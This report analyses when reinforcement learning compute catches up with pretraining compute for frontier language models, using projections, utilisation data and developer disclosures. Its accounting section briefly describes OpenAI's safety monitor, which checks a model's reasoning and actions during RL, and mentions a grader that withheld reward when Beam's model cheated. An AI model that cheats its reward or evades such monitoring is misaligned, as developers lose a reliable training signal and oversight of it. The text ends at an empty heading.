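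Sources use different starting percentages. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the ratio of RL chip-hours to pretraining chip-hours, which is 3.75%. Starting from that ratio, RL on a fixed base model would match pretraining compute in about six months.

A developer can also lower the amount of pretraining compute its own RL has to match by choosing a smaller base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) supposes, as a rough illustration, that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The ratio of post-training to pretraining would rise from 1% to 10% without any growth in post-training. That tenfold step towards parity would otherwise take four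 months at the middle pace, but it does not bring RL any closer to the largest run anywhere.

The last two rows of the table keep the base model fixed, so g is 1 and log10 g is zero. The formula then shrinks to:

wait in months = m × log10(F0 ÷ R0)

SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's list gives a low-precision estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o's training compute. If o1's RL took 6e23 FLOP and OpenAI's RL compute then grew tenfold every four months, it would have passed GPT-4o's pretraining compute around August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. If o1's RL took 1e22 FLOP, the same growth rate would put the catch-up date in the spring of 2026.

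Outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI kept the same base model from o1 to o3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought o3 probably used GPT-4.1, a model not much better than GPT-4o. If so, and if GPT-4.1 had its own pretraining run, the pretraining compute that reinforcement learning has to match changed between o1 and o3, though perhaps not by much. It also grew slowly for most other leading models. Epoch AI notes in its GPT-5 essay that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is at most about 1.6-fold growth a year, well below the fivefold growth of the largest runs. For the models people actually used, the amount to match therefore rose more slowly than the frontier trend suggests.

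A slowdown in RL growth also lengthens the wait less when the base is fixed. If RL compute grows tenfold every year instead of every four months, it takes three times as long to match a fixed base, but six times as long to match the largest pretraining run, because that run's compute is growing too.

### Why the line has to bend

RL compute can pass the pretraining compute of a fixed base model and keep growing at the same rate for a while, but it can't pass frontier training compute. Frontier compute is the size of the largest training run, and an RL stage is only part of a run. On the middle line, RL reaches the frontier at 3.6e26 FLOP in December 2025. Four months later, RL would be at 3.6e27 FLOP on that line, while the frontier trend reaches only 5.7e26. At about $2 million per 1e24 FLOP, the RL stage would cost $7 billion when the largest run of any kind costs about $1 billion. Either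 the frontier grows tenfold in those four months or RL growth slows down.

The same limit applies inside a single company's budget. Let r be a model's RL compute as a fraction of its pretraining compute. If the developer increases RL tenfold and leaves pretraining alone, the total grows by a factor of:

(1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r)

Toby Ord works through two cases in *How well does RL scale* (October 2025). When RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%, and a developer hardly notices the cost. When the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. If RL starts at 10% of pretraining, it multiplies the total by 1.8.

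The bend begins roughly at the last tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute before parity. If a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year, the 1.8-fold increase in total compute needed for that step takes about five months, slightly longer than the four months on the straight line. The previous tenfold step needs only a 9% increase, which takes less than a month, while the first tenfold step after parity needs a 5.5-fold increase, which takes about 15 months. Beyond parity, a developer whose chips are all in use cannot keep up with the straight line.

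OpenAI could have kept its RL compute growing at the old pace a little longer. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model and lacked the time and data to scale that up further. A company in this position can increase RL compute several-fold before its total training compute exceeds that of its earlier largest run. However, in September 2025 Epoch AI expected that tripling post-training compute would soon mean tripling total training compute, and concluded that the growth rate could not last "for much more than a year".

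Growth figures alone are usually not enough to predict when growth will slow. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) found that forecasts using S-curves, which rise quickly at first and then level off, tend to be poor unless the data run from before the curve's turning point to after it, because early growth carries little information about whatever will later slow it down. RL compute is easier to forecast in one respect, because the number of chips sets a ceiling that outsiders can estimate without relying on the shape of the curve.

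However, a shortage of training tasks could slow RL before a shortage of chips does, and the o1-to-o3 increase can't be used to predict when. Greenblatt left open where the tasks for models like o3 came from. If people had to build most of them by hand, a shortage of labour could slow RL growth well before the compute ran out. Growth could continue more easily if AI models or ordinary programs could generate the tasks. Because 20 months of delay depends so much on four months of fast growth, this uncertainty probably affects the date more than all the unknowns about R1.

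### How wide the range should be

The RL growth rate comes from two models released four to seven months apart. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so there is no scatter from which to estimate the error in the rate. Even with more data, a short record can leave the rate very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For the period since February 2022 alone, the estimate is similar, at 4.4-fold, but the interval is 1.5 to 11.8, even though that period covers more than two years and many models.

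Two later comparisons weakly support this pace. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes the step from Grok-3 to Grok-4 as a leap similar to the one from o1 to o3. Grok-3 came out in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July, so a tenfold increase between them would put m at about 5. Ord also infers a further tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5, released four months later, because o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on some tests, much as o1 did to match o3.

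Ord attributes the whole gain to compute, but some of it could have come from OpenAI finding better algorithms or training tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) raises this objection to Ord's wider argument, and adds that the argument depends on a few points from charts with no figures on the compute axis. Even if both comparisons are right, they only make it more likely that m was 4 or 5 in the first half of 2025. They cover the period up to August 2025, before the line should have begun to bend.

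Even much better data can give a wide range of dates. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* examines how long developers spend on a frontier run. That time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a narrow 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI expects that runs longer than about nine months won't be worthwhile. The projected date for reaching that limit is 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029.

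There isn't enough RL data to calculate an interval of that kind. The next table shows this report's own calculation of the catch-up dates that result from reasonable values of the four inputs when the target is the largest run anywhere.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute in January 2025 (R0) | 6e23 | 8e22 | 1e22 |
| Months per tenfold increase (m) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Frontier in January 2025 (F0) | 1e26 | 2e26 | 5e26 |
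| Frontier growth a year (g) | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Wait | 8 months | 23 months | 56 months |
| Catch-up date | September 2025 | December 2026 | September 2029 |

The early case uses the fastest version of Epoch AI's original inputs. The late case combines the corrected figure for R1-Zero, the longest plausible gap between o1 and o3, and a frontier at the level of Grok 4. Each case sets all four inputs to move the date in the same direction, so both are less likely than dates nearer the middle, but the range between them doesn't correspond to a specific probability. The middle case uses values for the starting level and the frontier that are roughly halfway between the extremes on a logarithmic scale.

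All three cases assume that RL compute grows at a constant rate until it reaches the target. The budget arithmetic makes this doubtful for the final tenfold step. A persistent slowdown would change the date far more than anything in the table. If RL compute grew only tenfold a year from January 2025, the middle case would move from December 2026 to late 2034. A different target could make the date earlier. With the middle values of R0 and m, RL compute would pass the pretraining compute of a fixed base model the size of GPT-4o in about March 2026.

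## What counts as parity: operations, chip time or money

The dates so far are for parity in FLOP. Developers plan and pay for training in chip-hours and dollars, and RL catches up sooner by those measures because a chip performs fewer operations per hour in RL than in pretraining.

Suppose a developer spends a million H100-hours on each stage. An H100's 16-bit peak is about 1e15 FLOP per second. If pretraining reaches 35% of that and RL reaches 10%, the totals are:

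pretraining: 1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.3e24 FLOP

RL: 1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.10 ≈ 3.6e23 FLOP

The two stages are equal in chip time, and in money if the developer pays the same hourly price for both. RL uses only 29% as many FLOP as pretraining. Matching pretraining's FLOP would take 3.5 million chip-hours of RL, which at $2 an hour would cost $7 million instead of $2 million.

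If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, RL closes a 3.5-fold gap in about 3 months. If RL compute grows only tenfold a year, closing the gap takes about 16 months. The slower case may be more relevant, because RL growth has to slow down around parity. In that case, RL would catch up in chip time more than a year before it caught up in FLOP, and a developer could truthfully claim parity at the earlier date. The dispute over how much RL went into xAI's Grok 4 is partly about which unit the company meant.

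### Why chips wait for memory

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it performs only 2 operations with each one. An H100 could perform about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one 16-bit parameter, so it uses about 0.3% of its peak speed when it writes a single answer. It uses more when it writes many answers together, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, but it needs to write about 300 at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Pretraining avoids this problem because it processes many tokens of existing text in parallel.

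Memory also limits how many answers a chip can write at once, because each answer needs its own cache of calculations on the text so far, and this cache grows with the answer. Mixture-of-experts models need even more simultaneous answers to keep the chip busy, because each expert works on only some of the tokens. Beam, an open model that the AI company Reflection announced in October 2026, has 256 experts in most layers and sends each token to 8 of them, so a typical expert works on one token in 32. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes writing text with such a model as limited by memory, with most of the chip's computing power idle.

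Utilisation falls further when answers differ in length. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) measured 13.7 trillion operations per second per chip while a whole batch was running, and 0.11 trillion near the end. An H100's peak is 989 trillion. Depending on the set-up, the chips spent 46% to 82% of the generation time on the last remaining answer.

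Developers can reduce the waiting by updating the model before the slowest attempts finish. Reflection trained Beam this way. Its median attempt took about 12 minutes, but in one of every five training steps at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. Updating early keeps the training chips supplied, but *TAILROLL* (2026) found that the chips generating the attempts still sit idle once they finish the short ones. The training chips can also sit idle. For the larger reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model family, the developers used 20 servers to generate attempts and 8 to train on them, and the 8 training servers still spent 75% of their time waiting.

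### How low RL utilisation gets

Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. Their pretraining range is somewhat below Epoch AI's usual figure because they assume H800 chips, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and connections. They base the RL range on the general argument that RL is largely inference, which keeps chips less busy than training does. The article's appendix gives a lower RL range, 1% to 10%, for the simulation behind its cost estimates.

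The lower range fits the available measurements better. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 96,561 H100-hours for the last stages of post-training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, mostly RL. About 18.7 billion tokens passed through the RL trainer. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 4.8e21 FLOP, or 1.4% of what the chips could have done in that time. Counting attempts that never reached the trainer would raise the figure somewhat.

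| Run | Stage | Utilisation (share of 16-bit peak) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Pretraining | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Pretraining | 35% (calculated) |
| Beam | Pretraining | 21%, or 18% including slow restarts |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 2–4% (calculated) |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Mostly RL | 1.4% (calculated) |

The Llama figure comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Olmo 3's base model took 1.12 million H100-hours to train, so the reasoning model's later training took 8.6% as much chip time. It used less than 1% as many FLOP, even if pretraining ran at only 15% utilisation.

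On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the 15–35% range is about 23% and the middle of the 1–10% range is about 3%. With those values, the gap between chip time and FLOP is sevenfold instead of 3.5-fold, and RL needs about 4 months to close it at the fast pace and 26 months at the slow one.

Developers publish higher utilisation figures for RL, but these often cover only part of the work. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the widely used RL software verl reports utilisation for updating the model but not for writing attempts. The measure in *ThunderSync* (2026) includes the time training chips spend waiting for attempts, but excludes the chips that write them. Using either kind of figure to convert a whole RL stage's chip-hours into FLOP would give too high a total.

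Long texts also lower utilisation in ordinary training. After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on longer texts, and utilisation fell to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of the drop is due to how Reflection counts operations, which leaves out attention, and attention takes up more of the work as texts get longer. But the drop suggests that RL on long tasks would run below pretraining's utilisation even if generation took no time.

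### Beam in chip-hours and in FLOP

Beam shows how much the choice of unit can matter near parity. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. The main RL stage used about 10,500 of the same chips for about four weeks, or 7.1 million chip-hours, which is more than twice the chip time of pretraining.

Reflection doesn't report how many FLOP Beam's RL used. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3e24 FLOP. RL would have matched that if its chips had run at 6% utilisation. At Olmo 3's 1.4%, RL would have used about a quarter of pretraining's FLOP, and at 20%, more than three times pretraining's FLOP.

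Beam's production RL jobs ran more than 80 million rollouts, which would have had to average about 220,000 tokens each to match pretraining in FLOP. The median rollout lasted 12 minutes, so most probably had far fewer tokens, although a minority of very long ones could raise the average a good deal. This rough check suggests that Beam may have passed parity in chip time while still short of it in FLOP.

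### What larger racks change

Newer server racks give a model a larger pool of memory. An H100 server connects 8 chips with 80 GB each. A GB300 rack connects 72 chips with more than three times as much memory each, or about 30 times the total. This can have a very large effect on generation, because any memory the parameters don't fill is available for caches. Beam's 16-bit parameters leave room for 213,000 tokens of cache on four of the latest chips, and 11.7 million on eight. With more cache, the chips can generate more answers at once, and so do more arithmetic each time they read a parameter.

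The fast connections inside a rack help too. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, describes a 20% gain in overall RL throughput from keeping closely linked parts of the work within one rack.

But pretraining also runs faster on these racks. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports about three times as many tokens per second per chip as on H100s in ordinary training. RL has to speed up more than threefold for the gap between chip time and FLOP to narrow. It probably does for a very large model that barely fits in an eight-chip server, but a small model has less to gain.

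Higher utilisation in RL brings the dates of FLOP parity and chip-time parity closer together. If a developer runs RL on the same chips for the same time, it performs more FLOP and reaches FLOP parity earlier. If it instead runs the same number of rollouts in less time, RL uses fewer chip-hours and chip-time parity comes later.

### Which work counts as RL

The European Commission (2025) gives the most detailed official rules on which compute to count, in its guidelines for the EU's AI Act, which uses training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. For most general-purpose models, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model poses "systemic risk", they count all compute meant to improve its capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data.

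Read narrowly, the first definition excludes rollout generation, which accounts for about a quarter of an RL stage's FLOP but most of its chip time. Beam's RL used up to 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for training, so the narrow count would exclude 82% of the chips.

**Discarded rollouts.** Under the broader definition, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on 10 has to count all 100. RL discards a lot of text. Reflection, for example, threw away Beam rollouts that missed their deadlines and dropped whole groups when too few attempts finished. A discarded rollout still takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 8 for one used in training. If a developer discards one rollout for each one it uses, RL's FLOP rises by 25%, while its chip time could nearly double.

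*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2026) counts RL compute in rollouts because a developer can't predict how many tokens the model will write. This is practical for planning an RL run, but pretraining has no rollouts, so they can't be used to measure parity between the two.

**Models that grade answers.** A simple program can check a mathematics answer with very little compute. In an early RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), scoring took 0.003 hours over 150 steps. In *RollPacker* (2025), scoring took 5% to 13% of the step time. A separate model takes more compute. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used one to judge each step of a web search, and training took 11.7 hours on five chips instead of 8.8 hours on four. The paper reports a 33% increase in time, but chip-hours rose by 66%.

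Grading can even take up nearly the whole budget, as in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), where RL trains a small model to suggest ideas for solving a problem. To score its suggestions for one problem, a larger model writes 1,024 answers and a judge checks each of them.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The system checks the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions for signs of dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI requires it for all RL with tools on its most capable models. If the 20% refers to chip time, and generation takes as large a share of an RL stage's chip-hours as it did for Beam, monitoring adds about 16% to those chip-hours. The Commission's guidelines exclude purely diagnostic work,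 so they would probably exclude monitoring. A judge that withholds reward when the model cheats, as Beam's did, is harder to exclude because it changes what the model learns.

**Tools and environments.** RL can reach parity in money before it does in chip time, because the developer also pays for the computers that run the model's tools, which add almost nothing to its FLOP or AI chip-hours. A model learning to write software, for example, needs computers to run its code. Beam's practice environments ran on more than 20 computer clusters, separate from the AI chips. Lambert reproduces figures from Microsoft AI in which the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns. The developer may also buy the tasks themselves, and Reflection found those from outside vendors good but expensive.

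If supervised training on examples from an RL-trained reasoning model counts as RL, the RL compute of Phi-4-reasoning-plus rises more than thirtyfold. Generating the examples can take even more compute. The Olmo 3 developers spent about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer generating data for several stages of post-training. That is 50 times the chip-hours of the 32B model's final reasoning training, although Morrison and colleagues warn that the two kinds of chip aren't directly comparable.

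### Merged specialists and reused base models

Some developers now use RL to train several specialist models, for example in coding, mathematics and conversation, and then combine them, instead of running one RL stage per model. According to Lambert, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the current method, and DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and others also use it. The final model writes its own attempts, and at each token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

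If ten specialist models each use a tenth as much RL compute as the base model's pretraining, they reach parity together, but none comes close on its own, and the final model may have had no RL of its own. Adding up all ten makes sense when measuring the resources used to make the model. The largest specialist's RL compute better indicates how far a developer can usefully scale a single RL run.

The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train specialists if a developer averages their parameters, but let the developer leave it out if it distils them into another model. Reflection made Beam by distilling two specialists into a model that hadn't been through their RL. On a literal reading, Reflection could leave the 7.1 million chip-hours of RL behind the coding and reasoning specialist out of Beam's total, even though Beam's pretraining took fewer chip-hours.

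When a developer reuses a base model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, there is a question of how to divide one pretraining run among several models. If three RL runs each use 40% as much compute as the base model's pretraining, each is well below parity, but together they exceed it. The sum is the right figure if one model went through all three runs in turn. If each run started again from the base model, no model received more than 40%, and the sum measures only the developer's total RL compute.

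The ratio also depends on how much of the base model's compute is assigned to each model built from it. Olmo 3's 32B base was used for both a reasoning model and an instruction-following one. The reasoning model's later training equals 8.6% of the base's chip-hours, or 17% if half of those chip-hours are assigned to each model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify somebody else's model take on legal obligations as providers if they use more than one-third of the original training compute. That threshold is based on all of the original model's compute, not a share of it.

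Leaving out the base model's pretraining can make RL look enormous. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 chip-hours for its main RL stage and 327 for all other training on top of the base model. RL was five times as large, or more than seven times with failed attempts included, but only because the comparison excludes the original pretraining, which others had done.

The table shows how each choice changes the parity date relative to a baseline that counts one complete RL run, with generation and updates, in FLOP unless noted. The target grows fourfold a year. The multipliers for discarded rollouts, specialists and repeated runs are illustrative, and the others come from the cases above.

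| Definition | RL relative to pretraining | Date if RL grows tenfold every 4 months | Date if RL grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, or money at equal chip prices | × 3.5 | 3 months earlier | 16 months earlier |
| Updates only | × 0.75 | Under a month later | 4 months later |
| Updates only, in chip-hours (Beam) | × 0.18 | 4 months later | 22 months later |
| One discarded rollout added for each one used | × 1.25 | Under a month earlier | 3 months earlier |
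| Grading model added, in chip-hours (search agent) | × 1.7 | 1 month earlier | 7 months earlier |
| Monitoring added, in chip-hours | × 1.16 | Under a month earlier | 2 months earlier |
| Imitation of RL-generated data added (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) | × 33 | 8 months earlier | 46 months earlier |
| Ten equal specialists added together | × 10 | 5 months earlier | 30 months earlier |
| Distilled specialists left out | Possibly close to zero | Much later | Much later |
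| Three equal RL runs on one base added together | × 3 | 2 months earlier | 14 months earlier |

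## What developers have disclosed about individual models

Developers have described the balance between RL and pretraining for only a handful of models, and rarely specify the unit. The earliest test of Epoch AI's projection is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, two months after the essay.

### Grok 4: equal bars without a unit

When it announced Grok 4, xAI said it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, with over ten times as much compute as before. A bar chart at the launch showed Grok 4 with the same pretraining compute as Grok 3, and with about as much RL compute as pretraining compute. The Information said Grok 4 had ten times Grok 3's RL compute. If the chart is to scale, RL compute rose from about 10% of pretraining compute for Grok 3 to about 100% for Grok 4 five months later.

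Elon Musk, who runs xAI, put it more loosely. R&D World quotes him as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2". Epoch AI estimates Grok 2 at 3e25 FLOP, and a hundred times that is 3e27, six times its estimate for Grok 4. Musk seems to have multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining, from Grok 2 to Grok 3, by a tenfold increase in RL, from Grok 3 to Grok 4. By the slide, Grok 4's total training compute was less than double Grok 3's:

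(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 1.8

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total at about 5e26 FLOP. An even split gives each stage 2.5e26 FLOP, which would be parity in FLOP. Other outside analysts think the bars show chip time, which leaves RL with a much smaller share of the arithmetic. They assume that xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% utilisation, and that Grok 4's pretraining was the same size:

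100,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 1e15 × 0.4 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

If utilisation in RL is three to four times lower than in pretraining, the same chip time yields about 9e25 FLOP. If it is five times lower, RL comes to 6e25. The factor of five comes from xAI's prices for both models, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Processing a prompt is similar to pretraining, and generating an answer is similar to RL, so the price gap may reflect a difference in chip time per token, though it may also reflect what customers will pay.

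| | Bars show FLOP | Bars show chip time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.5e26 FLOP | 3e26 FLOP |
| RL | 2.5e26 FLOP | 6e25 to 9e25 FLOP |
| Total | 5e26 FLOP | 3.6e26 to 3.9e26 FLOP |
| RL ÷ pretraining, in FLOP | 1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The release dates fit a match in chip time better than a match in FLOP. On those assumptions, pretraining took 216 million chip-hours. To match it in FLOP at a third of its utilisation, RL would have needed about 650 million chip-hours, or 135 days on all 200,000 chips. At a fifth of its utilisation, RL would have needed 225 days. xAI released the two models less than five months apart, so only the 135-day case fits, and only if the cluster did almost nothing else. However, xAI says that it made training six times more compute-efficient. If part of that gain came from higher utilisation in RL, the gap between the chip-time and FLOP readings is smaller.

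Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 are also hard to reconcile with each other. A separate Epoch AI page puts the training at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. The chips would have had to average 57% of their 16-bit peak to perform the estimated 5e26 FLOP in that time, well above the 38–43% that Meta reached when it pretrained Llama 3.1. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could explain the difference. The same chip-hours would yield only about 2e26 FLOP if they were split evenly between pretraining at 35% utilisation and RL at 10%, both in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that both of its figures are very uncertain. They are too uncertain to work out Grok 4's RL compute by subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, 4.6e26 FLOP, which would leave just 4e25.

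Grok 4 therefore probably used about as much chip time for RL as for pretraining, but 20% to 30% as many FLOP. Its estimated RL compute of 6e25 to 9e25 FLOP was at or above the top of the range projected in Epoch AI's essay. Starting from 6e23 FLOP in January 2025, RL would have reached 1.9e25 by July if it grew tenfold every four months, and 6e25 if it grew tenfold every three. xAI's RL compute grew no faster than the essay assumed, at tenfold in about five months, but it started from a higher level. Grok 3's RL compute would have been a tenth of Grok 4's, or 6e24 to 9e24 FLOP, which is at least ten times the essay's starting level.

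R&D World also reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival. If that is true, no other model at the time, including o3, had more than about 9e24 FLOP of RL, or 2.5e25 if the slide's bars show FLOP. Most outside guesses for o3 are already below those limits, so the claim does little to narrow them. Ba also made the claim at a product launch, and xAI couldn't see its competitors' records.

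### DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek scaled up post-training far more slowly. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, a model released in December 2025, the company put its post-training compute budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The R1 project in January had used 5.3% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. If "more than 10%" means only slightly more, the share roughly doubled in eleven months, whereas tenfold growth every four months would have multiplied it by over 500.

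The comparison is rough because V3.2's figure is a minimum for all of post-training and is a share of cost, which is closer to chip time than to FLOP. With RL utilisation 3.5 times lower than pretraining's, 10% in chip time is about 3% in FLOP. Still, even a true figure of 30% would leave DeepSeek nearly a hundredfold below the line that OpenAI's o1-to-o3 increase suggested. DeepSeek had fewer chips than the leading American developers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because at 10% of pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL would have taken about as much chip time as a pretraining run DeepSeek had already completed.

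For DeepSeek V4, the published size of the model shows how much text parity in FLOP would take. V4-Pro's pretraining comes to about 9.7e24 FLOP, and each RL token takes about 8 operations for each of its 49 billion active parameters:

9.7e24 ÷ (8 × 49 billion) ≈ 25 trillion tokens

R1-Zero generated roughly 20 to 50 billion tokens in its whole RL run, so V4-Pro would need at least 500 times as many. At 30,000 tokens an attempt, that is more than 800 million attempts, ten times the number in Beam's production RL runs. DeepSeek spread V4's RL over several specialist models before distilling them into one, so those tokens could be split among several shorter runs.

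### Composer 1.5 and borrowed base models

In February 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that it had used more compute to post-train its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. This is one of the few direct statements by a developer that post-training compute has passed pretraining compute. Cursor also said that it had scaled RL twentyfold beyond Composer 1, on the same base model. Composer 1 had come out a little over three months earlier, so RL compute grew at least as fast as it did between o1 and o3.

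But Cursor started from a base model that another developer had pretrained, which makes parity much easier to reach. Cursor could spend its whole training budget on RL, while the cost of pretraining stayed fixed. A company that builds on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, for example, can match its pretraining in chip time for about $5.3 million, at $2 per chip-hour. That is around 1% of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4. The fast growth is also less surprising, since a twentyfold increase from a low level needs few additional chips.

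Coding also suits RL unusually well. A program can run the model's code and test it, and a company with a code editor has a good idea of which tasks its users need done. A developer of a general-purpose model has to find tasks in many other fields, and some of those tasks are much harder to score.

Cursor's statement doesn't give the unit or the amount. The pretraining compute may also be uncertain, because a company that didn't pretrain the base model has to rely on what the original developer published or estimate the compute itself. "After pretraining" can also include more than RL. The comparison is clearer for Beam, whose main RL stage took 2.2 times the chip-hours of pretraining, because Reflection ran both stages itself.

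### Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have released a different kind of evidence, their models' pretraining loss. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5 and, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), proposed loss as a measure developers could use to compare their models and set shared safety limits. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

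Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −average of log(probability of the actual next token)

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower for better predictors. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92.

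Developers measure loss on the base model, so RL doesn't affect it. Pachocki adds that letting a model reason in writing doesn't lower its perplexity. If two models have the same loss but very different abilities, most of the difference in ability must come from what happened after pretraining or from how much the models write when they answer.

Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures:

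| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Each company measures loss on its own data, so Anthropic's 0.279 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.904.)

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. By contrast, OpenAI improved GPT-4.5 mainly by making the base model larger. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, but its score was only 10 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to RL, and Kaplan makes the same point about large-scale RL in general.

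The losses are also relevant to the dispute over whether OpenAI used the same base model for o1 and o3. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as they would if they shared a base. o3's loss is very slightly lower, so its base was not much better than GPT-4o's. It could be the same base with a little more training, or a different base of about the same quality.

None of this gives a figure for RL compute, and the scores can't be converted into one because the gain from a given amount of compute varies too much. Going from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, and Epoch AI guessed that the early OpenAI reasoning models had taken less than 20% more training compute than their base models. Going from o1 to o3 added 6.5 points with ten times the RL compute, and some of that gain may have come from o3's tools and longer reasoning. The position of o3 in the table is compatible with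 an RL stage of either 1e23 or 1e25 FLOP.

Equal loss doesn't prove equal pretraining compute either. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the Claude models are at least similar, at 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4e25 for 3.7 Sonnet, but they are rough. The 3.7 Sonnet estimate is based on remarks that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1e25 to 1e26. That range is too wide to show whether the model had an RL stage half as large as pretraining.

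Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. If pretraining compute changed as little as the loss did, the amount that OpenAI's RL compute had to match was nearly constant for most of 2025.

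OpenAI and Anthropic may also have begun large-scale RL at different times. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the capability scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's best models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that RL caused both speed-ups, though the later one is usually attributed to AI coding agents accelerating research. This is an inference from the timing and shape of two noisy curves. If it is right, a catch-up date estimated from OpenAI's models would be about a year too early for Anthropic.

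### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

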